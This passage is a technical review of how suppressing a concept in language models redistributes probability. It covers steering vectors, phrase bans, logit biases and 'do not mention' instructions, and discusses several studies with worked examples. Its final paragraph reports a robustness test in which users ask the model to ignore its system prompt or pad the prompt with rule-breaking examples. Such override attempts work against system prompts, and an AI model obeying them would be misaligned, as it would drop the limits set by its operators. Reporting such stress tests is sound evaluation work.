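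If people label a few hundred of the answers by hand, they can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them. With a false-alarm rate of a and a miss rate of m, the corrected mass is

(flagged share − a) / (1 − a − m)

Researchers should label answers from before and after the intervention separately, because steered text is often odd and the judge may make different mistakes on it than on unsteered text.

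For some categories, a short program can replace the judge. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used programs to check 20 rule-based concepts, such as "include a telephone number in your response", but kept a judge for fluency and relevance. A program applies the same rule every time, but for some categories, such as outdoor plans, no simple rule recognises every case.

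### Scoring fixed answers

Multiple-choice questions avoid sampling altogether. The model computes the logits of "A" and "B" in one pass, and the researcher reads them off.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Tübingen, used 36 sets of such questions, each about one behaviour. One set tests for short-sightedness by offering 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. For each question, the thesis takes the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. This difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Three metrics build on it:

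- The effect size is the change in the logit difference when the vector is added.
- The share of anti-steerable samples is the fraction of questions on which the change goes the wrong way.
- The steerability score is the slope of a straight line through the average logit difference at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5. Braun ranks the 36 behaviours by this slope.

None of the three metrics measures the total probability of the two answers. If "A" and "B" fall from 0.60 and 0.30 to 0.06 and 0.03, the logit difference stays at 0.69, even though 91% of the probability is now on other tokens. The metrics also don't show what the model would write if it could answer freely.

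Logit changes on individual prompts can reveal effects that averages hide. Braun built each steering vector from 250 pairs of prompts, added it to a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it on 500 other prompts. The experiment used seven ways of writing the training prompts. Averaged over all behaviours, all seven shifted the logits in the intended direction, but the logits shifted in the opposite direction on between 29% and 43% of the test prompts. For individual behaviours, that share ranged from 3% to 50%.

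A vector with no connection to the behaviour would presumably push about half the prompts each way, so a share of 50% doesn't mean that the vector reliably has the opposite of its intended effect. The share also counts a tiny reversal the same as a large one, so readers need the effect size too.

The thesis links the failures to disagreement within the training data. Braun measured the cosine similarity between each training pair's difference in activations and the average difference, which is the steering vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals for behaviours whose individual differences pointed roughly along the average. Differences that disagreed partly cancelled out in the average, shortening it. A typical individual difference was about twice as long as the average vector for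 the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable.

A second predictor is how well the vector separates the two groups of training activations. Braun measured this by dividing the distance between the group means along the vector by the spread within the groups. Greater separation correlated with better steering. A developer can calculate both predictors from the training data before steering the model.

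Better training prompts did not make the vectors reliable. Vectors built from different types of prompt for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. They agreed much less on individual prompts, where results for some pairs of prompt types were negatively correlated. Braun concludes that the unreliable behaviours have no single direction inside the model that a fixed vector could follow. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one model and one way of building vectors.

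A developer who wants to remove a category should look at prompts one by one, because subtracting a vector could make the unwanted answers more common on prompts where it works in reverse, even while their average rate across all prompts falls.

### What AxBench scores

AxBench, a benchmark from 2025 for comparing steering methods, scores free text. The steered model answers instructions from a public collection called AlpacaEval, and a judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on three questions. As Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe them, the questions are whether the text naturally includes the target concept, whether it responds to the instruction, and whether it is correct English. With c, i and f for these scores, the total for one answer is their harmonic mean:

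3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Each answer's total is the harmonic mean of its three scores, so it is zero if any score is zero. For example, if someone asks for a poem and a model steered towards baseball writes "baseball baseball baseball", the judge might give it 2 for the concept and 0 on the other two scores. The ordinary average would be 0.67, but the harmonic mean is 0. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 have a harmonic mean of 1.5. The benchmark then takes the ordinary average of the totals for all answers.

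The score depends heavily on the steering strength, so AxBench chooses the strength on some instructions and reports the score on others. Wu and colleagues follow this protocol with five instructions for each purpose. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, an average of five has a standard error of 0.36, which is large on a scale of 0 to 2. Averaging over hundreds of concepts mostly removes this noise when comparing whole methods, but the result for any one concept remains uncertain. Jørgensen and Hansen use 20 instructions per concept and repeat the split many times.

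Jørgensen and Hansen re-examined the AxBench result that simple baselines did better than sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a model's activations into many components. Researchers label these components with concepts and use them for steering. When Jørgensen and Hansen selected and labelled the components by their own method, the autoencoders came close to a light form of retraining, though not to prompting. A low concept score can therefore mean that a component has the wrong label, even though steering with it works well.

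Wu and colleagues scored suppression by reversing the concept score from s to 2 − s, so an answer without the concept got 2 points. They also had another model rewrite the instructions to elicit the concept, because otherwise an answer could get full marks just because the instruction gave no reason to mention it. On this measure, telling the model to avoid the concept still scored higher than their steering vectors.

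The suppression score reveals little about the remaining answers, as the weekend example shows. A perfect judge would give every coherent suggestion 2 points for relevance and 2 for fluency, outdoor plans 0 for the reversed concept score, and broken text 0 for fluency.

| Outcome | Outdoor | Home | Travel | Other | Broken text | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.0 |
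| Conditional target | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Freed mass all goes to "home" | 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Every answer is "home" | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Freed mass all goes to broken text | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

A model that tells everyone to stay home gets the maximum average total. This total is the sum of each category's probability times its score. The surviving categories all score 2, so moving probability between them doesn't change the total.

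The table also gives the original model the same overall score as the one that produces garbage half the time. Publishing the three scores separately would show the difference, since the original loses points on the concept and the broken model loses them on fluency. Separate scores would still not distinguish the conditional target from producing "home" every time.

### Measures of redistribution

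*FishBack* (2026) defines a measure much closer to what is needed, the off-target distortion. The paper divides the vocabulary into concept tokens and all other tokens, rescales the probabilities of the other tokens to sum to one before and after steering, and takes the KL divergence between the two resulting distributions. The distortion is zero if the other tokens keep their relative proportions. It is also zero if the intervention does nothing, so it can only be interpreted alongside the drop in the concept tokens' total probability.

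The distortion measure also applies to only one token at a time, so it can miss large distortions in longer texts. In the earlier A/B example, the token-by-token ban has zero distortion at both steps because the permitted tokens keep their ratios each time. Yet opening B ends up with 10% of the texts, compared with 92% under exact conditioning. Detecting this difference requires counting complete answers.

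Standards other than keeping the proportions can also be reasonable. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) describes an ideal intervention in which probability moves only within matched pairs, such as from "father" to "mother". Suppose "father" has a probability of 0.3, "mother" 0.1 and "friend" 0.6, and "father" is removed. Under the paired ideal, "mother" rises to 0.4 and "friend" stays at 0.6. Under the conditional target, "mother" rises to about 0.14 and "friend" to about 0.86. As in the blue bus example, a researcher has to decide which result is correct before measuring the distance from it. By the paper's standard, ordinary steering falls short because it can shift probability to the unrelated "friend".

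Probability may also move to words that nobody thought of as alternatives. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, and tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. A researcher who tracked only sensible substitutes for publishing terms would have missed these increases.

### A four-step test

A test for redistribution in whole answers could go as follows:

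1. Before running anything, write down the categories and the rules for borderline cases. Include one category for everything else and one for broken text.
2. Draw the same number of answers from the original and the modified model, at the same temperature, and estimate the mass of every category in both.
3. Leave out the unwanted category, rescale the remaining masses to sum to one, and compute the KL divergence of the modified model's masses from the original's. The rescaled original is the conditional target.
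4. Repeat the comparison on unrelated prompts.

Suppose a developer tries this on the weekend question with 1,000 answers from each model.

| Category | Answers before | Answers after | Share after, without outdoor plans | Conditional target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor plans | 500 | 20 | – | – |
| Staying home | 300 | 784 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Travel | 150 | 147 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Other plans | 50 | 49 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
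| Broken text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppression worked well, with outdoor plans down from 50% to 2%. The redistribution is uneven, and the divergence calculated in step 3 is 0.09. The ordinary KL divergence between the two models, which includes outdoor plans, is 0.68. About 0.60 of this comes from the fall in outdoor plans and 0.09 from the uneven redistribution among the other continuations.

Whether a divergence of 0.09 could be due to chance depends on the sample size. With 1,000 answers from each model, random variation alone would produce a divergence above 0.009 only about one time in twenty, so the lopsidedness is real. With 100 answers from each, that threshold rises to 0.09, and the developer could not be sure. The uncertainty then comes mainly from the original sample rather than the after-sample, because half of the original answers are outdoor plans, leaving only 50 to estimate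 the target from.

Fixing the categories beforehand prevents the developer from choosing ones that hide a change. For example, merging home, travel and other plans into "no outdoor plan" after seeing the results would make the divergence zero. Categories fixed beforehand can still hide changes, such as a shift from reading to television among the answers about staying home. Grouping outcomes can only lower a KL divergence or leave it the same, so the figure from step 3 is a lower bound on the change in the texts.

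If the original model produced no broken text in 1,000 answers and the modified model produces it once, the divergence is infinite. The developer can add half an answer to every count, or report the share of broken text separately.

The test should also use several wordings of the question and compute a separate divergence for each. If the freed probability goes to staying home under one wording and to travel under another, the pooled answers might look proportional. Braun's reversals suggest that such differences between prompts are common, at least for steering vectors.

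Step 4 checks specificity, the degree to which an intervention changes only what it was meant to change. For the soup recipe, the categories might be vegetable, meat and fish soups. Outdoor plans have almost no probability there, so the conditional target is the original distribution and the calculation stays the same. First comparing two batches drawn from the unmodified model gives the divergence to expect when nothing has changed.

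But the proportions of vegetable and fish soups can stay the same while the recipes get worse. Researchers who work on steering have therefore urged their colleagues to report lost performance with every result, for instance from shortened versions of standard tests, or as a change in perplexity on well-written text. Braun asks for broader measures of quality, coherence and unintended effects in open-ended writing. Perplexity can mislead when the goal is removal, because a model that no longer suggests outdoor plans may well give hiking guides a lower probability. Its perplexity on them will then rise even if it still writes good soup recipes. The text used to measure perplexity should therefore contain as little of the unwanted category as possible.

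## Experiments with word bans and instructions

A developer can suppress unwanted words without changing the model, either by changing how tokens are chosen or by changing the prompt. Researchers who tested these approaches mostly measured whether the unwanted words became rarer. Few counted what replaced them, but some published figures allow a rough calculation.

### Backtracking from a banned phrase

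In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) aimed to remove the stock phrases of machine-written fiction, which they call slop. They had Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model write 2,000 pieces of fiction and compared the word frequencies with those in human writing. The name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as common in the model's texts, and the word sequence "heart hammered ribs" (leaving out small words such as "against") was about 1,200 times as common.

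Most such phrases are several tokens long, which makes an ordinary token ban clumsy. If the vocabulary splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", blocking the first token also blocks every other word that starts with it. The Antislop sampler, a program that runs alongside the model, therefore acts only once a whole banned phrase has appeared:

1. After each new token, the program checks the text against the list of banned phrases.
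2. If it finds one, it deletes the text back to the start of the phrase.
3. It multiplies the probability of the phrase's first token, at that position only, by 10^(−10s). The ban strength s lies between 0 and 1.
4. It draws a new token, after a filter called min-p has removed every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's.
5. If the draw produces the same token again, the program lets the phrase stand, because it could otherwise loop forever.

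The list can also include patterns with gaps, such as "It's not X, it's Y." When Paech and colleagues added this pattern to the list, a small Qwen model stopped producing it altogether.

In the earlier A/B example, where opening A had a probability of 0.9 and led to banned text 99% of the time, the sampler redistributes probability differently from the token-by-token ban. At full strength, the sampler goes back whenever the banned text appears and then almost never picks A again. Texts that open with A and end harmlessly keep their original 0.9%, and B gets the remaining 99.1%. The conditional target is 8.3% for A and 91.7% for B, while the token-by-token ban gives 90% and 10%. Ignoring the min-p filter, the sampler's KL divergence from the original is 2.27, close to the minimum of 2.22 and far below the ban's 4.1.

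The remaining error is in the opposite direction. Removing a banned phrase doesn't make harmless texts with the same opening more likely. If "voice barely above a whisper" is on the list, "voice trembling" stays about as likely as before, and the freed probability goes to sentences that don't have "voice" at that point. The min-p filter adds a second distortion by removing unlikely alternatives that proportional scaling would keep.

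### When no alternative is plausible

A strict ban causes trouble when the user needs the banned word. Paech and colleagues illustrate their soft ban, which is any setting with s below 1, with a request for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is on the list. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.0005. With s at 0.2, the sampler cuts "Tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about 5% as likely as "Tapestry", and the filter in this example removes every candidate less than 10% as likely as the top one. Only "Tapestry" remains, so the sampler picks it despite the ban.

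The result depends heavily on the strength, s. At s = 0.4, the same calculation gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.000099, a fifth that of "Mural". Both words pass the filter, so the model would write "Mural" about five times out of six in an essay about tapestries. At that strength, the soft ban works only if the needed word is more than 10,000 times as likely as its most likely alternative.

An explicit request for the word may well make it that likely. Paech and colleagues asked for 500-word stories that used a banned phrase exactly three times. They report that, with s at 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of banned phrases from ordinary stories and fully allowed those requested in the prompt. A looser request, such as the one for the essay, is a harder case because the model can more easily write about something else.

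### Comparison with token bans and training

The sampler is slow. A list of 1,000 banned phrases cut the number of tokens generated per second by 69%, and a list of 8,000 cut it by 96%, though few users would need a list that long. Paech and colleagues therefore also trained the model itself to suppress the phrases, using the sampler to produce the training data. Each time the sampler goes back, it records the text before the banned phrase, the phrase's first token, and the alternatives that passed the filter. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

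They compared two training methods on these records. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. Their own method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), raises several alternatives at once. One penalty keeps the logits of all tokens outside the comparison close to their original values, and a looser one limits how far the logits of the rejected token and the alternatives can move. FTPO stops pushing an alternative once its logit exceeds the rejected token's by a set margin, 2 by default.

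The table gives the results for Gemma 3. GPT-5 graded the quality of the writing, mainly for coherence, repetition and errors. Word variety combines several measures of how many different words and phrases the texts contain, scaled so that the original model scores 100.

| Method | Phrases on the list | Fall in banned phrases | Writing quality | Word variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 67.8 | 100 |
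| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

The sampler removed all the banned phrases, and the resulting text scored slightly higher for quality than the original model's. The token ban did far worse because it blocked the first token of each phrase everywhere. With 8,000 phrases banned, so many first tokens were blocked that the model could no longer write ordinary words. Its text was misspelled, repetitive and incoherent, and its quality score fell to 28.

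The comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO because the table uses a β of 0.1, the setting that controls how far training may move the model. In a separate test with 1,000 phrases and a β of 1, DPO removed 75% of the phrases and lost less than 1% in quality. FTPO removed 94% in that test with a similar loss, so its advantage was smaller than in the table. FTPO also did less well on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, where it reduced banned phrases by 66%. That model was prone to repetition after training, and Paech and colleagues retrained only its final layer.

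Paech and colleagues also published the average change in logits for one FTPO run, which roughly indicates where the probability went. The rejected tokens fell by 3.93, the alternatives rose by 1.23, and all other tokens fell by 0.26. The odds of an alternative against one of these other tokens therefore typically rose by a factor of e^1.49, or about 4.4, whereas the conditional target would leave those odds unchanged.

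FTPO is therefore designed to favour replacements that the model already found plausible. It shouldn't give all the freed probability to the most likely one, as the squeezing effect does, because the formula pushes hardest on the alternatives that are furthest behind. The safeguards are essential. When Paech and colleagues effectively switched off the margin rule, the rejected logits fell by 7.02 and 98% of the banned phrases disappeared, but the model ended up repeating single words.

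These scores don't show which words replaced the banned ones. The training pipeline's settings file offers a hint, because it schedules a second round of counting to catch overused phrases that emerge after the first set is gone. According to a comment beside that setting, two rounds are enough to catch most of them. Some of these phrases would emerge even under proportional sharing, since every remaining cliché would become a little more common. Paech and colleagues also cite earlier work on machine translation in which models replaced banned words with slightly different spellings or closely related word forms.

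### One fixed bias for every token

Many companies that offer models over the internet don't let customers run their own sampler, but do let them add a fixed number to the logits of chosen tokens. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, extended this to the whole vocabulary. Their method learns one number δ(z) for each token z and adds it to that token's logit at every step, whatever the text so far. The probabilities change as they do under the steering rule, with δ(z) in place of αM(z).

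To find the biases, the program has the unmodified model write many answers to each training problem and checks which are correct. It then samples positions in the correct answers and credits the token at each one with 1 divided by the probability the model gave it there. The division keeps tokens from earning credit merely by being common. A token's average credit estimates how often an answer would be correct if that token were inserted at a random position. The program adds a small constant to each average, takes the logarithm, and shifts the resulting biases so that they average zero over the vocabulary.

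Cohen and colleagues tried this on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. On 5,000 competition maths problems, accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.1%, each with a margin of error of about 1.3 points. It also rose from 22% to 29% on a set of only 45 science questions, a gain of just three correct answers.

They then learned a second set of biases, this time rewarding short answers. For each set, they compared every token's probability with and without the biases at the places where the biased model wrote that token. Of the tokens that appeared, the accuracy biases made 137 more likely and 5,602 less likely, and the brevity biases made 141 more likely and 4,023 less likely. The table shows some of the families they sorted the suppressed tokens into. The last column gives the average change in log probability as a multiplier.

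| Biases trained for | Suppressed family | Examples | Typical multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Connecting words of a lecture | "Moreover", "Therefore" | 0.48 |
| Accuracy | Openings of a new question | "Question" | 0.48 |
| Accuracy | Names from word problems | "Alice", "Kevin" | 0.74 |
| Brevity | Remnants of course websites | "Practice", "Community" | 0.58 |
| Brevity | Section headings | "Explanation", "Solution" | 0.63 |
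| Brevity | Openings of a derivation | "Using", "Given" | 0.70 |
| Brevity | Checks of the result | "Check" | 0.73 |

The biggest gains in the accuracy set went to the end-of-text token and to "Problem", which the test program also treated as the end of an answer. Together they became about five times as likely, on average, where they appeared. Much of the freed probability therefore went to ending the answer. A list of topics would miss this shift because the model stops instead of replacing the explanation with other text.

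With the brevity biases, the average length of Llama's answers to the maths problems fell from 941 tokens to 864. A Gemma model's average fell from 316 to 299, and a Qwen model's didn't change. Cohen and colleagues chose settings that kept accuracy on a validation set near its original level. Stronger settings made Llama stop too early and get more answers wrong. Cohen and colleagues also warn that the biases penalise a useful check as much as a pointless one, because the bias on "Check" is the same at every position in the answer.

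A token may appear among the suppressed families even if its own bias wasn't negative, because when "Problem" becomes more likely at some step, every token that kept its logit becomes less likely there. Some of the sorting also looks like chance, since the geometry label "AC" gained probability while "AB" and "OA" lost it. All the biases applied together, so the experiment can't show what happens to an answer when only one family, such as the checks, becomes rarer.

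### Telling a model not to mention something

In the suppression test by Wu and colleagues, a plain instruction worked better than their steering vectors. But an instruction not to mention sheep contains the word "sheep". In 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues described a similar difficulty in people, who find it hard not to think of a white bear after someone tells them not to. Two studies have looked for this effect, called ironic rebound, in language models.

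In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested nine openly available models, from GPT-2 Small to OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 billion parameters. They built 5,000 prompts, each with a topic, an instruction not to mention a particular word, and up to 1,024 tokens of distractor text. In one prompt, the topic is farm animals, the forbidden word is "sheep", and a sentence about cows and pigs follows. The distractor was related to the topic, grammatical filler, or a restatement of what came before. At the end of each prompt, they measured the probability that the forbidden word would come next.

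Rebound, measured in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the forbidden word's probability minus that logarithm's average after the longest 5% of distractors. One bit means that the word is twice as likely as after a very long distractor, and three bits mean that it is eight times as likely. A negative value counts as suppression.

Eight of the nine models showed clear rebound, and the ninth, GPT-OSS, showed almost none. In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, rebound averaged 2.8 bits with related text, 2.6 with filler and 0.3 with restatements, over the whole range of lengths and with negative values counted as zero. Mann and colleagues conclude that related text causes the strongest rebound, but it had the highest average in only five of the nine models.

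The abstract also claims that rebound grows with longer distractors, but the detailed results suggest the opposite. Wherever rebound occurred, it had fallen to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of lengths, with distractors ranked from shortest to longest. In its abstract, a second published version of *Don't Think of the White Bear* keeps the conclusion about related text but makes no claim about length.

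Language models' tendency to repeat recent words could explain this pattern more simply, because the forbidden word is nearest when the distractor is short. "Sheep are farm animals" might raise the probability of "sheep" just as much as "do not mention sheep". The baseline can't separate the effect of mentioning the word from the effect of forbidding it, because it uses the same prompts with the same instruction, only further back. Mann and colleagues also ran prompts without the instruction and defined a score for that comparison, but the rebound figures in bits aren't based on it. A convincing test would need a third set of prompts that mention the word without forbidding it.

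The choice of models makes the simpler explanation more likely. GPT-2 had no training in following instructions, so for that model "do not mention sheep" is like any other sentence containing "sheep". Mann and colleagues also disabled attention heads in Llama 3, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Of more than 1,000 heads, 15 to 20 accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. Heads that copy recent words could produce the same result, whether or not the prompt forbids anything.

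Bits measure relative change, so they don't show how often a model would break the instruction. A rise from one in a million to eight in a million is three bits, but users wouldn't notice it.

### What models write under such an instruction

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked at complete answers. They chose 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and white bears, and wrote 136 requests that might naturally bring up one of them, such as "Describe an arctic environment." The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answered each request under five conditions. The table gives the share of answers that named the concept and the average similarity in meaning between the answers and the concept.

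| Addition to the request, for white bears | Answers that name the concept | Similarity to the concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Include white bears | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| Do not mention white bears | 0% | 0.284 |
| Do not mention them, with a description in place of the name | 0% | 0.282 |
| Do not mention flowers | 12.3% | 0.299 |

The zeros probably overstate how well the instruction works, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded from their analysis of these conditions any answers that named a forbidden concept. The direct instruction has 375 answers, while the other conditions have 408 each. If all 33 missing answers named the concept, the true rate could be as high as 8%, hardly lower than the 10% without any instruction.

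The remaining answers were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than matched answers to the plain request. Similarity was higher by 0.012, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.021. Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, was 0.23, conventionally a small effect. Asking the model to include the concept raised similarity by 0.120, ten times as much.

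Ramnauth and Scassellati interpret the drift as the forbidden concept leaking into the text, but their own control condition casts doubt on this. Telling the model not to mention flowers brought its arctic descriptions closer to white bears than telling it not to mention white bears did. Compared with this control, forbidding the concept *lowered* the similarity by about 0.012. Perhaps any "do not mention" instruction changes the style or content of an answer in a way that raises the similarity. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the control still includes the 12% of answers that named the concept, which presumably raise its average.

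The concept also remained detectable in the model's activations. Ramnauth and Scassellati trained probes, simple classifiers that score the presence of a concept in the activations from 0 to 1. In the last layer, at the tokens associated with the concept, the average score was 0.26 for the plain request, 0.85 when the request forbade the concept and 0.87 when it asked for the concept. The order was the same in most layers, but at the last token in the third layer, for example, the forbidden concept scored 0.67 and the requested one 0.37.

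A prompt that contains the concept's name is likely to produce a high score. To rule out this explanation, Ramnauth and Scassellati used prompts that forbade only a description, such as a large white arctic mammal. Averaged over layers, Llama's score was 0.55 for these prompts, compared with 0.14 for the plain request and 0.77 for a request for the concept. The order was the same for Mistral and Gemma models. But a description also puts the meaning in the prompt, so the probes may only be detecting what the model has just read. The probe results don't show that this information affects what the model writes.

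### Two different claims about rebound

The two studies have similar titles but support different claims. Mann and colleagues found that a forbidden word is more likely to come next shortly after the instruction than long after it. Ramnauth and Scassellati compared forbidding a concept with not mentioning it and with asking for it. They conclude that their results don't consistently support the strong form of rebound, in which forbidding a concept makes it more active inside the model than mentioning it does. The instruction also didn't make the word more frequent in the answers, even when missing answers were counted in the least favourable way.

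Both findings can be true of the same model. A forbidden word could be several times as likely as it would be after a long distractor and still almost never appear in a finished answer. The comparison with the plain request matters most to a developer who wants to know whether the instruction backfires, and it shows no sign that the word becomes more common. It also provides little evidence that the instruction helps, because the word was already rare in most of these answers. A category with half the probability, like the outdoor plans in the weekend example, would be a much better test.

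Neither study measured how the probabilities of the alternatives changed. Mann and colleagues tracked a single word, so the probability it lost or gained could have moved to or from "goat", "cow" or a full stop. Ramnauth and Scassellati reduced each answer to one similarity score, which would be the same for many different mixtures of seals, foxes and icebergs. They do describe one case in which models told not to mention self-harm frequently turned to crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care. The probability seems to have gone to closely related subjects, as in the example of the blue bus, but they did not count how often those subjects came up without the instruction.

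## Experiments that change a model's internal activations

Unlike an instruction, a steering vector can steer a model away from a concept that the prompt never mentions. Many experiments show that this changes how often the concept comes up, but fewer measure which continuations become more likely instead. The closest thing to a direct test comes from research on social stereotypes, where benchmarks already sort continuations into categories.

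### The wedding vector

In the best-known early experiment, Turner and colleagues (2023) steered GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, toward the topic of weddings. They ran the model on the word "weddings" and on a blank prompt, recorded the activations just before layer 16 each time, and used the difference as their steering vector. They added this vector at a strength of 1 to the activations at the start of whatever text the model was reading, then let the remaining layers run as usual.

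The test of next-token probabilities used 300,000 web documents, split into sentences. Half of the documents contained at least one of nine wedding words, such as "bride" or "honeymoon". On wedding-related sentences, the steered model's perplexity was 0.875 times the original's, so each token got about 14% more probability on average. On unrelated sentences, perplexity was almost unchanged, at 0.994 times the original's. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence lowered perplexity almost as much on related sentences, to 0.890 times the original's, but raised it by 13% on unrelated ones.

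They also compared individual tokens in 500 of the documents. The tokens that gained the most probability were mainly about weddings. Those that lost the most had no obvious theme, and their losses were smaller than the gains. The added probability for wedding words seems to have come in small amounts from many other tokens. But both measurements cover only tokens that appear in the documents. If the model gave a word a high probability but the writer chose another, that word could have lost a lot of probability without affecting either result.

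The effect on free writing was much larger. After the opening "I went up to my friend and said", about 2% of GPT-2-XL's continuations contained a wedding word. Adding the vector at the sixth layer, where it was most effective, raised that to more than 90%.

These tests were about promoting a topic, where the developer chooses which continuations gain probability and the open question is which ones lose it. When a developer instead removes one kind of continuation, the open question is which others gain its probability.

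The text that replaces a suppressed continuation can be odd. In one of the paper's examples, Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for "I talk about people getting hurt" from those for "I NEVER talk about people getting hurt", then added the difference to GPT-2-XL's activations as it continued a story about a rock flying towards a child. The original model wrote that the rock hit him in the head. The steered model wrote that the rock "was never talked about" and went on about a family secret. The injury disappeared, but the vector had introduced *not talking about something* as a topic. This is the most striking of three continuations, so it only illustrates what can happen.

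They also tried to make text less toxic by adding a "Love" minus "Hate" vector. For OPT, with 6.7 billion parameters, the average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112. The text's perplexity rose from 8.9 to 13.8, and its similarity in meaning to the prompt fell from 0.369 to 0.329, so some of the probability taken from toxic text probably went to text that was less fluent or less related to the prompt. For Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, all three changes were smaller, with toxicity falling only from 0.114 to 0.108.

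Later results were less encouraging than the wedding test. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reports that steering vectors tend to worsen models' performance, often by a large margin, and that many papers don't measure this or underestimate it. Braun's vectors also often had the opposite of the intended effect. The near-perfect ratio of 0.994 came from one vector applied at low strength in one small model. When Turner and colleagues tried a similar wedding vector at a strength of 100, the model still wrote about weddings, but in broken sentences.

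### A vector trained for both directions

Two prompts are enough to calculate a vector like the one for weddings. Wu and colleagues instead train their vectors on examples, using their method Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). For each concept they use 72 instructions, each with an ordinary answer y and an answer yᶜ that incorporates the concept, such as a reply to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

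Let s(y) be the average log probability per token that the model gives to answer y. RePS looks for a vector w that makes two differences large:

Δ⁺ = β⁺ · s(yᶜ) − s(y), with w added to the activations

Δ⁻ = β⁻ · s(y) − s(yᶜ), with w's direction taken out of them

Training minimises −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), averaged over the examples, where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The weight β⁺ is larger when the original model is less likely to give the concept answer, and it is never below 1. The weight β⁻ follows the same rule with the answers swapped, so it is usually 1.

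"Taken out" has a precise meaning here:

h′ = h − [max(0, h·w) / ‖w‖²] · w

The formula removes any part of the activation h that points along w, and otherwise leaves h unchanged. For example, suppose h extends 3 units along w on a prompt about bridges and 0 units on a request for a soup recipe. The formula reduces the bridge prompt's value to 0 and leaves the soup request's at 0. Subtracting 5 units from both would move them to −2 and −5, outside the range where they started.

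This difference matters because Wu and colleagues trained with the careful formula but tested suppression with plain subtraction, at negative strengths. They compared their vectors with vectors trained in the usual way, by raising the probability of the concept answers. They also compared them with a system prompt, which was an instruction to avoid the concept, written by GPT-4o mini and placed before the user's message. The table shows the combined suppression scores out of 2, where higher is better.

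| Model | Layer steered | System prompt | Usual training | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 10 | 1.397 | 1.211 | 1.205 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 20 | 1.396 | 0.936 | 0.929 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 20 | 1.447 | 1.154 | 1.100 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 31 | 1.431 | 0.862 | 0.834 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 22 | 1.297 | 0.912 | 1.035 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 24 | 1.258 | 0.940 | 1.031 |

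The system prompt did best everywhere. RePS was slightly worse than usual training on the Gemma 2 models and better on the larger Gemma 3 models. The layer made a bigger difference than the training method, and subtracting a vector late in the network seems to work less well. Each layer of the Gemma 2 models had its own list of concepts, but the system prompt scored almost the same on both lists, so the concepts probably don't explain the difference between layers. The comparison has no row for the unsteered model, so it is hard to tell how much suppression a score of 1.0 represents.

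The ranking changed when users tried to override the restriction. Wu and colleagues used 20 rules that a program could check, and added requests to ignore the system prompt. With the 27-billion-parameter model, the system prompt scored 0.275 when it came before the user's message and 0.135 when it came after, while the RePS vector scored 0.734. The figures for the 12-billion-parameter model were 0.427, 0.171 and 0.870. Larger models follow instructions better, including the user's instruction to ignore the system prompt. The vector isn't part of the text, so the user has no instruction to override. In another attack, which filled the prompt with examples of rule-breaking answers, the vector did about as well as a system prompt placed after the user's message and much better than one placed before it.

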